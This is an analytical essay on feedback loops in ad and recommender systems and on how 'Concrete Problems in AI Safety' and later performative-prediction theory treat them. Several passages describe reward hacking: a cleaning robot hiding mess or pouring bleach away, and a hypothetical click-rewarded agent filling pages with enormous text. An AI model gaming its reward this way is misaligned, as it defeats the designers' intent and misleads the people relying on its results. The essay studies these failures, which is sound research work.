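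After 30 days, the new item has had 6,000 showings and about 150 clicks. The red team estimates its click rate at 2.5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and keeps the favourite at 4 per cent. More data of this kind would only make the team more confident in that choice. A random item would need a click rate above 8 per cent in normal type, twice the favourite's, to replace it. The site loses about 9,800 clicks a day because of the mistake.

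Small type also makes exploration appear to lose more clicks. If a typical random item would have a click rate of 2 per cent in normal type but has 1 per cent in small type, exploration loses about 600 clicks a day instead of 400. A team that loses this many clicks and discovers nothing has good reason to explore less.

The failed tests could have the same cause. Suppose an improved click model recommends the new item to 1 per cent of users. The item is still rare on the site as a whole, so it stays in small type and loses, 2.5 per cent to 4 per cent. The improved model would have won if the red team had launched it everywhere.

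### Why a correct log does not help

The red team's choices are properly random, and its log can record every probability correctly. For an item $a$, its estimate then settles at

$$\sum_f \beta(f \mid a)\,c(a,f)$$

where $c(a,f)$ is the item's click rate in font $f$, and $\beta(f \mid a)$ is the share of its random showings that the blue team's code prints in that font. For the new item, the share in small type is 1, so the estimate is 2.5 per cent. This is the right answer for an item that appears rarely. If the red team made the item its regular recommendation, the blue team's code would switch it to normal type and its click rate would rise to 5 per cent.

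Importance weighting cannot correct for the switch, because the red team leaves the font out of its weights and so assumes that the rule for choosing the font stays the same. Including the font would mean dividing by the logged probability that the new item appears in normal type, which is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues, whose Microsoft service was designed to log such data correctly, state that estimates from a log predict future performance only in a stationary environment, where the reward for a given action in a given context comes from a fixed distribution. That condition fails here. They list changes in later processing steps among the things that break it, and their service copes with change by learning continuously. This would not help in the font example, because nothing changes until the red team promotes the item, and the team has no reason to do so based on its data.

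The trap would be harder to escape if the blue team's model scored each item only by its past clicks. The new item would then stay in small type even after promotion, and the page really would earn 2.5 per cent. Researchers who study several programs learning at once call a similar situation a "shadowed equilibrium". *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a poor combination of policies that improves only if all the learners change together. In an example from *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), two learners earn 5 with their usual actions and 10 if both switch to better ones, but only 1 if one switches alone, so each learner's own experiments make the better action look worse.

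### Weak contracts

Bottou used the example to argue that machine learning disrupts software engineering. An aeroplane has about three million parts, and engineers can manage that many because a standard screw comes with a specification, so nobody has to redesign its alloy and thread. Programmers rely on similar specifications, called contracts. A sorting routine sorts whatever data it receives, so a programmer can use it in ways its author never imagined.

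A trained model comes with a much weaker contract. If its maker promises that it recognises 1,000 kinds of object with an error rate below 1 per cent, that promise refers to a particular test set. A programmer who uses the model on different pictures may get nonsense, and Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining might not help.

Later work supports his doubt about retraining. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can worsen a second model that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the second one. For instance, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A model that uses those representations to identify breeds would then have less information about how breeds differ. Wu and colleagues also produced such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

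*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, another writes sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence. When researchers corrected the list for a photograph of a teddy bear, the new caption included a person who wasn't there. Kästner and colleagues nevertheless consider this a more severe form of an old problem. Ordinary software also has weak specifications, and telephone engineers found long ago that call forwarding and call waiting can conflict over the same call.

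In these cases, influence runs only from one model to the next. The red and blue teams also shape each other's training data, which Bottou treated as a separate difficulty. A learning algorithm's output depends on its training data, "which itself depends on every other module". A stronger contract for the red team's code might promise to find the item with the highest click rate, but the code already does that for the fonts the items currently get.

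Bottou's proposals for stronger contracts included training models to handle as many different queries as possible, instead of maximising average accuracy, and letting them decline to answer when unsure. These could help with unfamiliar pictures but would not help the red team, because it has plenty of data on the new item and a precise estimate.

### Should a manager have noticed?

Bottou anticipated the objection that a manager of the two teams, or the software architect, should have paid more attention. He replied that micromanagement does not work because it does not scale. Two teams form only one pair to check, but 20 teams form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

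This is a good reply to the idea that a manager should understand every interaction. It is weaker against a general rule, such as requiring every team that changes an item's appearance to record the change in a shared log. The red team could then see that the new item had 6,000 showings in small type and none in normal type, and so had no data on its click rate in normal type. Somebody would still have to suspect that type size matters, among all the differences between pages.

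### Randomising both choices

To measure the missing click rate, the site has to show the new item in normal type. Showing it about 3,500 times would give the red team roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a 5 per cent click rate is better than 4 per cent. How long that many showings take depends on whether the teams coordinate.

| What the teams randomise | New item's showings in normal type per day | Time to reach 3,500 |
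|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0 | Never |
| Items and fonts, each on a separately chosen 2% of pages | 2 | About 5 years |
| Fonts on every page with a random item | 100 | 5 weeks |

If both teams explore separately, their random choices rarely fall on the same page. Coordination solves this, but the blue team has to print many poor items in normal type, where they may draw attention away from the rest of the page. The red team also has to use the results to judge each item in the font it would get after promotion.

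The number of random page views needed rises quickly with more teams. Ten teams with two options each can produce 1,024 different pages, so the 20,000 random page views a day would give each version about 20 views, even before those views are divided among the 100 candidates. Many teams exploring separately also add noise. If 20 teams each explore on 2 per cent of pages, about a third of all pages contain at least one random choice.

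The site could also test the two systems together by giving a small group of users the red team's new model and a separate copy of the blue team's model that trains only on that group's clicks. The new item would appear often within the group, so the copy would learn to print it in normal type. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied this kind of separation in tests where two competing recommenders learn from each other's data. Separation reduced the resulting bias in their simulations but left each algorithm with less training data. If the group were 1 per cent of users, the copy of the blue team's model would learn from 10,000 page views a day instead of a million.

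### How often do tests interfere?

Such measures may not be worthwhile if systems on the same page rarely affect each other's results. For *A/B Interactions*, Microsoft checked every pair of A/B tests that ran on a single day in each of four major products. An example of an interaction is red text that works well on a grey background but is invisible on a red one. Three products had no detectable interactions, and in the fourth they affected about one in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric. No interaction turned a significant benefit into significant harm.

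This is strong evidence that engineers can usually run separate tests at the same time, although the check could have missed small interactions. It has little bearing on the red team's problem, because the blue team is not running a test. The same font system acts on both groups in the red team's test, so comparing pairs of tests would find nothing.

Interactions matter in some cases. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two simultaneous tests on a LinkedIn product page, one of content and one of layout. When the tests were analysed separately, the best new layout raised the conversion metric by 26 per cent. With the old content it raised the metric by 49 per cent, and the best content and layout together raised it by 96 per cent. The separate tests had picked this same combination, although Hosseini argues that only a joint analysis could have identified it. The joint analysis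 gave the team a much better estimate of the gain.

Hosseini also simulated two changes that each reach 30 per cent of users. For users who get only one change, the first adds 3 points to a metric and the second adds 4, but users who get both lose 3 points. Separate tests favour both changes because few users get both. According to Hosseini, launching both is the worst choice, but this ranking compares averages over different groups of users. Averaged over all users, launching both gains 1.2 points, as much as launching the second change alone and more than launching the first alone. If each change reached 40 per cent of users, separate tests would still favour both, but launching both would then be a mistake, because it would gain 1.2 points while the second change alone would gain 1.6.

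### Learners that share what they know

Some conflicts between learners need better communication instead of more random data. In *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) examined recommenders in which fast models, called nominators, propose items and a slower ranker chooses among the proposals. Both kinds of model used LinUCB, which explores nearly optimally when used alone.

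In one example, one nominator can propose only an item worth 1/2, while another chooses between items worth 1/4 and 3/4. The ranker has learned these values from earlier training. When the second nominator proposes the item worth 1/4 to learn about it, the ranker shows the item worth 1/2 instead. The nominator learns only from items that users see, so its estimate for the item worth 1/4 stays uncertain, and it mostly keeps proposing that item instead of the one worth 3/4. The losses continue indefinitely, and in simulations they were larger when the ranker had more training.

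Hron and colleagues ended this deadlock by adding three lines of code that copied the ranker's estimate to the nominator whenever the ranker was more certain. Copying estimates would not be enough in the font example, because neither team has data on the new item in normal type. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) later found, using synthetic and real data, that interactions between the two stages substantially affect performance.

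Advertising companies now have systems that closely resemble the red and blue teams. An ad-ranking model chooses the ad, and another model chooses its picture, title and layout, together called the creative. *Parallel Ranking of Ads and Creatives in Real-Time Advertising Systems* (2023) warns that the ad-ranking model predicts clicks less well without information about the creative, and combines the two models for training. Pinterest's version, which Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PinDCO*, trains the two models jointly. The creative model predicts only how much a creative changes the ad's chance of a click, and the system sometimes picks a creative at random to collect data.

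Pinterest's engineers also allow for the attention that a large ad takes from its neighbours. They multiply each creative's score by

$$1-\tanh\big(k(r-1)\big)$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, where $r$ is the creative's height relative to the original and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k$ at 0.5, a creative that is 20 per cent taller loses about 10 per cent of its score, so it has to score about 11 per cent higher to compete with the original. In live tests, the whole system raised the ad click rate by 3.09 per cent and also improved measures for the page as a whole. Its random choices vary the creative but not the ad, so an ad that ranks low because users first saw it with a poor picture may still get no second chance.

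## What the 2016 paper on AI accidents took over and left out

About a year after Bottou's keynote, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought some of this engineering work into the study of AI safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, meaning harmful and unexpected results from a system that somebody designed for a particular task. They set out five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

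- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way past it.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones, although people can check its work only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: it should try out ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
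- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can do harm even if the objective is right, because the system has too little data or the wrong data.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah called most earlier discussion of AI risk hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to base the discussion on real machine learning research. Ad placement suited this aim because ad systems were already running on a very large scale.

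### Popular ads in larger type

Amodei and colleagues list feedback loops as one of six sources of reward hacking. In such a loop, part of the objective reinforces itself until it drowns out what the designer meant to measure. Their example is an algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type brings more clicks, so an ad with a short burst of popularity is "rocketed to permanent dominance".

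They give no numbers, and whether the burst lasts depends on the gain. Suppose a site shows two ads and sets their type sizes in proportion to their clicks in the previous round. If an ad's click rate is proportional to its type size to the power $k$, then

$$r_{t+1} = q\,r_t^{\,k}$$

where $r_t$ is ad A's clicks divided by ad B's in round $t$, and $q$ is what that ratio would be with equal type. On a logarithmic scale, $k$ is the gain of the loop. The table shows what happens if the ads are equally good ($q = 1$) but A gets 20 per cent more clicks in one round by luck.

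| Effect of doubling the type size | $k$ | A's clicks relative to B's, next round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the clicks | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 2 times the clicks | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.8 times the clicks | 1.5 | 1.31 | 3.99 |

An ad's lucky lead grows only if doubling the type size more than doubles the clicks, which seems unlikely. With $k$ at 0.5, the better ad stays ahead, but the loop still distorts the measure, because an ad that is 20 per cent better ends up with 44 per cent more clicks.

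An ad's position on the page is a more plausible cause of lasting dominance. In Bottou's context C1, an ad gets four times as many clicks at the top as it does below, and a worse ad can stay at the top once it gets there.

### Where the example came from

Amodei and colleagues credit the type-size example to the 2012 version of the Bing paper by Bottou and colleagues, but neither that version nor the 2013 revision contains it. The nearest thing in the 2012 version is the mainline, where high-scoring ads appear and users are more likely to notice them.

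The ad example more likely comes from the 2014 paper by Sculley and colleagues, in which one component uses another model's click predictions to set the type size of news headlines. Amodei and colleagues cite that paper next to the Bing paper when they first mention feedback loops. They may have changed the headlines to ads and cited the wrong one of the two papers. Bottou's keynote also has an example about type size, but in that example small type puts new items at a disadvantage, and Amodei and colleagues cite the keynote only in a later passage on contracts.

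The slip matters because the cause is different in the two versions. In the headline version, two components influence each other through the readers, which makes it a hidden feedback loop, and engineers would have to look outside the click model to find the cause. In the 2016 version, a single ad placement algorithm does everything, so engineers would find the cause in its objective and display rule.

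### Is the loop a case of Goodhart's law?

Amodei and colleagues call the type-size loop a special case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main example of the law is a cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach. Bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, but the robot can also earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

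The ad loop fits the general wording of the law, because clicks are a reasonable sign of an ad's usefulness until the site uses them to set the type size. It fits less well with Amodei and colleagues' explanation that the measure fails under strong optimisation. The robot wastes more bleach the harder it pursues its reward, but the ad loop needs only a fixed formula for type size, with nothing pursuing clicks. Similarly, two fixed pricing rules were enough to produce the $23 million book.

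The two problems also need different fixes. If engineers know how type size affects clicks, they can divide out that effect and keep using clicks as their measure. But if a robot pours bleach away, no similar correction would make bleach use a good measure of cleanliness.

The 2012 Bing paper contains a clear case of Goodhart's law. Bottou and colleagues mention advertisers who write deceptive ads that attract many clicks and then send users to spam sites. The search engine favours ads with high click rates, so these advertisers have a reason to get clicks by any means.

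Goodhart's law doesn't cover the direct feedback loop that kept ad D off the page, because clicks would have measured D's usefulness well. The engine collected no clicks on D because it had stopped showing the ad. In Amodei and colleagues' scheme, this failure belongs with those caused by insufficient data under a correct objective. But their pages on safe exploration and distributional shift do not mention ad systems that choose their own training data, so the most common warning in the engineering papers has no clear place in the scheme.

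### Counterfactuals and contracts

Amodei and colleagues end their discussion of distributional shift by recommending two ways of thinking about it. One is counterfactual reasoning, for which they cite the 2013 version of the Bing paper and the work of Swaminathan and Joachims. Using a model in a different setting from the one it learned in raises the question of what would have happened if the world had been different. They are excited by this research but think much remains to be done before it can handle very complex settings.

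They also describe importance weighting, though without reference to ads. If the training inputs $x$ follow a distribution $p_0$ and the model will have to deal with a distribution $p^*$, each training example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

This looks like the formula used at Bing, but the engineers there knew both probabilities because they had drawn the reserve multipliers at random. The makers of a speech recogniser would have to estimate how common each kind of recording is in the two settings.

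The weights are also useful only if the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and worry that it could lead to silent failures. Bing's engineers relied on a similar assumption about how users respond to a page, but they could check their estimates against a second group of live pages.

The other recommendation is "machine learning with contracts", for which Amodei and colleagues cite Sculley and colleagues, Bottou's keynote and a talk by the computer scientist Percy Liang. They think the most important failure is that most trained models come with a guarantee only for data distributed exactly like the training data, which is hard to check and rarely true.

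In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues hope for systems that work under "weaker contracts", whereas Bottou had complained that trained models offer "weak contracts". They were asking for the same thing but used "weak" differently. Bottou meant that the model's maker promises too little. Amodei and colleagues meant that the promise should depend on fewer conditions, which makes it more useful to a programmer.

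One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is to make assumptions about only part of the problem. In a linear model $y = w \cdot x + v$, for example, an engineer may assume only that the error $v$ averages zero for every input $x$. With enough data, the estimated weights $w$ then remain correct even if the mix of inputs changes.

This could help an ad system if the mix of queries changed but users still responded to each page the same way. It would not help the red team, because the click rate of a given recommendation depends on what the blue team's code does with it. Bottou discussed this problem with learning algorithms separately from the weak contracts of trained models, and Amodei and colleagues adopted only his point about trained models.

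### A bridge from technical debt to safety

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, had connected technical debt with AI safety a year earlier. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) argued that machine learning did not yet meet even ordinary engineering safety standards, such as those for bridges. Trained models were opaque, hard to divide into independent parts, poorly understood and fragile. One program for recognising names was 92 per cent accurate on one dataset and 58 per cent accurate on another that looked similar.

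Steinhardt cited the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything", from Sculley and colleagues, when discussing the difficulty of dividing models into parts. Amodei and colleagues say that informal writings by two of them, including this essay, inspired parts of their paper. The essay is therefore good evidence of how the idea of technical debt reached the 2016 paper, but not of how feedback loops did, since it neither discusses them nor cites the Bing paper. Steinhardt mentions the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices, as a consequence of opaque systems, although trading programs that reacted to one another's sales also played a part.

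Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) provides a weaker clue. Steinhardt told the funding organisation that computer scientists could verify only simple contracts, such as that a number stays within a range, and lacked the mathematics to state broader ones. The notes list Bottou first among researchers to consult. This fits with how the later paper uses the keynote only for contracts.

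The ad cases complicate another argument in Steinhardt's essay. He argued that an AI that has learned false facts can detect the error when its predictions fail, but may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. In context C1, however, the model predicts every click rate exactly and is still wrong about which ad is better. The engine never shows ad D, so it never tests its prediction for that ad. A system that selects its own data can therefore keep a factual error for as long as its results are good by its own measure.

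### The ledger

The table compares the main ideas in the engineering papers with what Amodei and colleagues did with them.

| Idea | Taken over? | Treatment in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-amplifying objective | Yes | A named source of reward hacking |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Mostly | A way of thinking about distributional shift |
| Contracts | Partly | Applied to trained models, not to learning algorithms |
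| Missing data on options not shown | Hardly | Only general remarks about insufficient data |
| Random choices as a remedy | Hardly | Exploration appears mainly as a danger |
| Several learners that affect each other | Hardly | Additional learners appear mainly as safeguards |
| Slow reactions of users and markets | No | – |
| Distributional shift caused by the model | No | The new distribution does not depend on the model |

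Amodei and colleagues propose ten approaches to reward hacking, none of which involves collecting data at random. They agree that every learning agent has to explore, but they focus on the harm exploration may do. This change of emphasis is sensible for robots, because a helicopter that tries a random manoeuvre may crash, whereas a news site that tries a random article loses a click.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests letting an agent experiment freely where even its worst action would do limited harm, as with a small drone flying well above the ground. Bing's random reserves, which caused no significant change in clicks or revenue, were a working example. The paper doesn't mention that engineers had already explored safely on 22 million pages, or that the resulting log could be used to test many other settings.

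Amodei and colleagues are more optimistic than Bottou about adding learners to a system. They suggest making the reward function itself an agent, which would search for cases that the main system rates highly but a person would not. They also suggest that parts of a system with different objectives could check one another. In Bottou's example, the blue team's model misleads the red team even though both teams want to show people what they like. A second learner can therefore make the first learner's data misleading even when their goals do not conflict.

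Slow reactions are the most surprising omission, because the 2012 Bing paper has a whole section on them. For users, Bottou and colleagues assume that people click less on ads if past ads were irrelevant. Suppose a small change to the system immediately changes clicks by $D$ per cent and the average relevance of the ads by $r$ points, and users click $s$ per cent more for each extra point of relevance that they have come to expect. Once users have adapted, the total percentage change in clicks under this model is about

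$$D + s \times r$$

For example, a change to a search engine might immediately increase clicks by 3 per cent but lower relevance by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If users click 2 per cent less for each point by which their expectations fall, their reaction reduces clicks by 4 per cent, leaving the search engine with about 1 per cent fewer clicks than before the change.

To measure users' reaction, Bottou and colleagues proposed showing slightly worse ads to randomly selected users for a while and then treating everybody alike. If the selected users still clicked less, their earlier experience would be the cause, and the time until the difference disappeared would show how long the effect lasts. They reported no results from this experiment. Amodei and colleagues expected more serious problems from agents that act over long periods but did not discuss how people adapt to a system during those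 periods.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out shift caused by the model because of how it sets up the problem. It assumes a training distribution $p_0$ and a different distribution $p^*$ in use, as when a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings is used on noisy ones. It mentions that distributions can also drift over time but leaves this aside for simplicity.

If $p^*$ is fixed, engineers can collect examples from actual use, retrain the model and expect it to improve. Retraining may not help if the model itself changes $p^*$. Bottou and colleagues open their 2012 paper with credit card fraud, where the decision to decline a payment can change how fraudsters behave and what data the card company collects. A detector retrained on last month's fraud then has to catch fraudsters who have already adapted to the previous version. McMahan and Muralidharan's endless calibration cycle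 had the same cause, since every correction changed which ads appeared. Theorists began studying this kind of problem a few years later.

### "Only" a temporary loss of revenue

Amodei and colleagues play down the harm from feedback loops in the ad systems of their time. They say the loops lead only to a temporary loss of revenue, because engineers can catch "obviously broken feedback loops" in testing or replace the system when it gets bad results. Amodei and colleagues add that such problems may take a great deal of engineering work and often go undetected in larger systems.

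That last remark describes the engineers' examples better than the main claim does. The usual check finds no error in context C1, and the red team takes its failed tests as good news. The loss is temporary only if somebody eventually notices it. Graepel and colleagues put search advertising at $25 billion a year. If undetected loops cost search engines 1 per cent of that, they would lose $250 million a year, but the 1 per cent is invented because the papers on ad ranking contain no measurement.

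Other systems can harm more than a company's revenue. The bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform increased late-night use, and an error in the Swedish banks' valuation network could affect how much people borrow. But the evidence of serious harm from search ads is limited, and Amodei and colleagues were probably right that a poor ad ranking is a minor accident compared with a failure in a field such as industrial control.

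### Training the reward in advance

One of the paper's ten approaches, "reward pretraining", specifically targets feedback. Engineers train the reward function beforehand on a fixed set of examples and then freeze it, so nothing the agent does later can change it.

In the type-size example, the site could print all ads in the same size for a month, train a model of their appeal on those clicks, and use the frozen model to set type sizes from then on. An ad 20 per cent more appealing than its rival would get type 20 per cent larger. With $k$ at 1.5 it would receive 58 per cent more clicks than its rival, but these clicks would not enlarge its type further.

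The remedy works only with suitable training data. If the site trained the model on its ordinary log, in which popular ads already had larger type, the existing distortion would become permanent. In C1, the wrong order could become permanent. To get suitable data, the site has to show ads in equal type or in random positions, so the remedy depends on the kind of experiment that the 2016 paper leaves out.

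Amodei and colleagues acknowledge another drawback: the system can learn nothing more about the reward after training. Sculley and colleagues had noted the same problem with frozen copies of a changing signal. A model of what makes an ad appealing would probably last longer than MSN's news policies did, but it would also become outdated. The site could update the model without restoring the loop if it kept randomising a small share of pages and trained the model only on those.

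Capping the maximum reward, another item on the paper's list, would be easier to apply but would achieve less. A maximum type size would stop the growth, but an ad that reached it by luck would still get more clicks than an equally good rival and so would keep its large type.

### From ads to agents

Amodei and colleagues moved on from ads so quickly because they expected systems to become more autonomous, act in more complex environments and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions continually affect what it experiences next. A complicated agent has more ways to hack its reward, much as a long program has more bugs, and once it has found an easy source of reward, it has no incentive to stop.

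"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also treats bad objectives as more than isolated mistakes by individual designers, because similar failures had occurred in very different settings. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. If such failures have general causes, researchers can look for remedies that apply across many systems.

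The type-size example supports their prediction. The site in that example follows a fixed formula, but a reinforcement learning agent with clicks as its reward could choose any type size. It would learn that large type brings more clicks for almost any ad, and might fill the page with enormous text. This would fit their definition of reward hacking much better than the original loop does, because the agent would be exploiting the measure and not just passively distorting it.

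*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is less convincing on autonomy, where it argues that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm because people can correct them. A user can ignore a bad recommendation, but cannot see the items that a recommender never shows. The paper's broad category of reward hacking also obscures differences in how failures can be fixed. Bugs, a cleaning robot's wasted bleach and self-reinforcing ad clicks may all count as reward hacking, but engineers already had a tested method for the clicks, which was to separate an ad's appeal from the effect of how a site displays it. That method is of little use against the other two.

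### Checking the five problems against real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) with real cases, so they did not discuss reward hacking or the ad loop.

The examples for safe exploration were two car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. American investigators officially attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could check recordings of how their test drivers behaved, but rarely did. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver relied too heavily on the car's Autopilot and did not react in time.

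For scalable oversight, they described a cancer centre in Texas that invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals instead. Regulators approved an important new drug after a trial with 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few for Watson to change its advice. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

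Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers pay too little attention to organisations, to the people a system affects, and to everyday engineering such as integration and maintenance. Sculley and colleagues had written about this kind of engineering, and Amodei and colleagues cited them twice. The criticism therefore applies to what Amodei and colleagues took from the Sculley paper. They used its points about objectives and data but left out its account of teams that unknowingly depend on one another's systems.

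Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to check their list of problems against real cases. The type-size loop would have failed that check, because Amodei and colleagues gave no instance of it and credited it to a paper that does not contain it. The same objection applies to the engineers, since Sculley and colleagues and Bottou also used mostly invented examples.

The Tesla crash resembles a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out, in which users slowly change their behavior in response to a system. A driver who has seen the car cope well for months may pay less attention, and so become less able to catch its errors as the software improves. A test with alert drivers would then overestimate how safe the car is in ordinary use.

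Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to fit each problem, so these cases cannot show how often organisations rather than algorithms are to blame. The crashes are also loose examples of exploration. Amodei and colleagues use the word for actions that look worse than the alternatives but from which the agent may learn something, whereas both cars were apparently driving as well as they could.

The 2016 paper already answers part of the criticism. Amodei and colleagues deliberately covered only accidents, described research on privacy, fairness and misuse as urgent, and wrote that methods against side effects could not replace extensive testing and careful designers. But the Uber crash was an accident by their definition, and a working safeguard that managers hardly use does not fit well under any of the five problems.

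## Later theory of models that change their own data

When fraudsters adapt to a fraud detector, the detector changes the data it has to handle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a theory for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They cite the 2013 Bing paper but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they evidently did not need the latter to find the problem.

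### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let every model $\theta$ produce its own distribution, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and judge the model by its average loss $\ell$ on the data that result from using it:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

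A model is optimal if no other model has a lower "performative risk", which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

An optimal model need not be stable. In a version of the coin example from "Performative Prediction", a forecaster announces the probability of heads, and the true probability is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is stable, because the true probability is then also 0.75. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 0.83. It is too high, since the true probability rises only to 0.77, but the coin becomes more predictable, and the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

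Bottou's context C1 has two stable results, one with each item on top, and the model predicts click rates exactly in both. The wrong order has a slightly lower squared error, 0.097 per page against 0.106, because it brings fewer clicks and rare clicks are easier to predict. An ad system therefore needs a loss that counts missed clicks, or the model that is optimal under the theory may not be the one the system's owners want.

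The numbers in C1 are invented, but *Performative Power* (2022) cites a measurement from real search ads. Moving an ad from the second slot to the top added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21 per cent of the second slot's average. In C1, the top position quadruples clicks. With a 21 per cent effect, a model that ignored position would keep a worse ad on top only if that ad's clickability were at least 83 per cent of its rival's. The measurement is an average, so the effect may be much larger on some pages.

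### When retraining settles

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly a given set of data pins down the best model.
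- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

The gain of retraining is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and the condition keeps it below 1.

In their simplest example, the model predicts one number $\theta$, the outcome is $1+\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is squared error, for which $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal. Suppose $\theta$ is a published forecast of attendance at a weekly event, in hundreds of people. A hundred people come regardless of the forecast, and every hundred in the forecast attract another $\varepsilon$ hundred. Each week, the organisers publish the previous week's attendance as the new forecast.

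| Round | Forecast with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | Forecast with $\varepsilon$ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |
| Eventually | 2 | No limit |

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the forecast settles at 200 people and is correct. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, the forecast is always lower than the attendance it causes. A stable forecast exists at minus 500 people, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value.

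The condition also fails if a tiny change in the model can change the data abruptly. Suppose a traffic service forecasts 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road. Drivers all avoid the road if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and otherwise they all take it. If the service retrains each day on only the latest day's traffic, its forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 and are wrong every day. McMahan and Muralidharan's calibration cycle works the same way, because an ad drops off the page at a cutoff.

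*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a modified procedure reaches stability no matter how the data respond to the model. The learner repeatedly trains on all its data so far, and at the end it picks one of its past models at random instead of using the latest one. In the traffic example, the forecasts would hover around 0.5 and the average squared error would fall from 1 to about 0.25. The result is stable because no fixed forecast would have done better on the same days, but the forecasts would give drivers no useful information.

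### Settling on the worst model

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This guarantees that the models are close only if the bound is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk if $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

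A shop promoting a product can have the same mathematical structure. It chooses a promotion effort $\theta$ between 0 and 4, at a cost of $\theta^2/2$, and earns $y\theta$, where the product's popularity $y$ is 0.75 times the effort. At an effort of 4, popularity is 3 and the profit is 12 − 8 = 4. A model that treats the popularity of 3 as fixed recommends an effort of 3, which lowers both popularity and profit to 2.25. Each further round of retraining cuts the effort by another quarter, so effort and profit shrink toward zero. The bound does not rule this out, because it allows the stable and optimal efforts to be up to 6 apart, and the whole range is only 4.

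The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever engineers deploy it. People may take time to react, but their reaction cannot depend on earlier models. The 2013 equilibrium method makes a similar assumption. Users who have learned to ignore ads under one model keep ignoring them under the next, so this version of the theory leaves out some of the slow reactions that Amodei and colleagues also omitted.

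### Borrowers who adjust to the model

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with the records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. A bank predicts who will default on a loan, and applicants change three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Each applicant shifts each of these features by $\varepsilon$ times the model's weight on it, which doesn't change whether they default.

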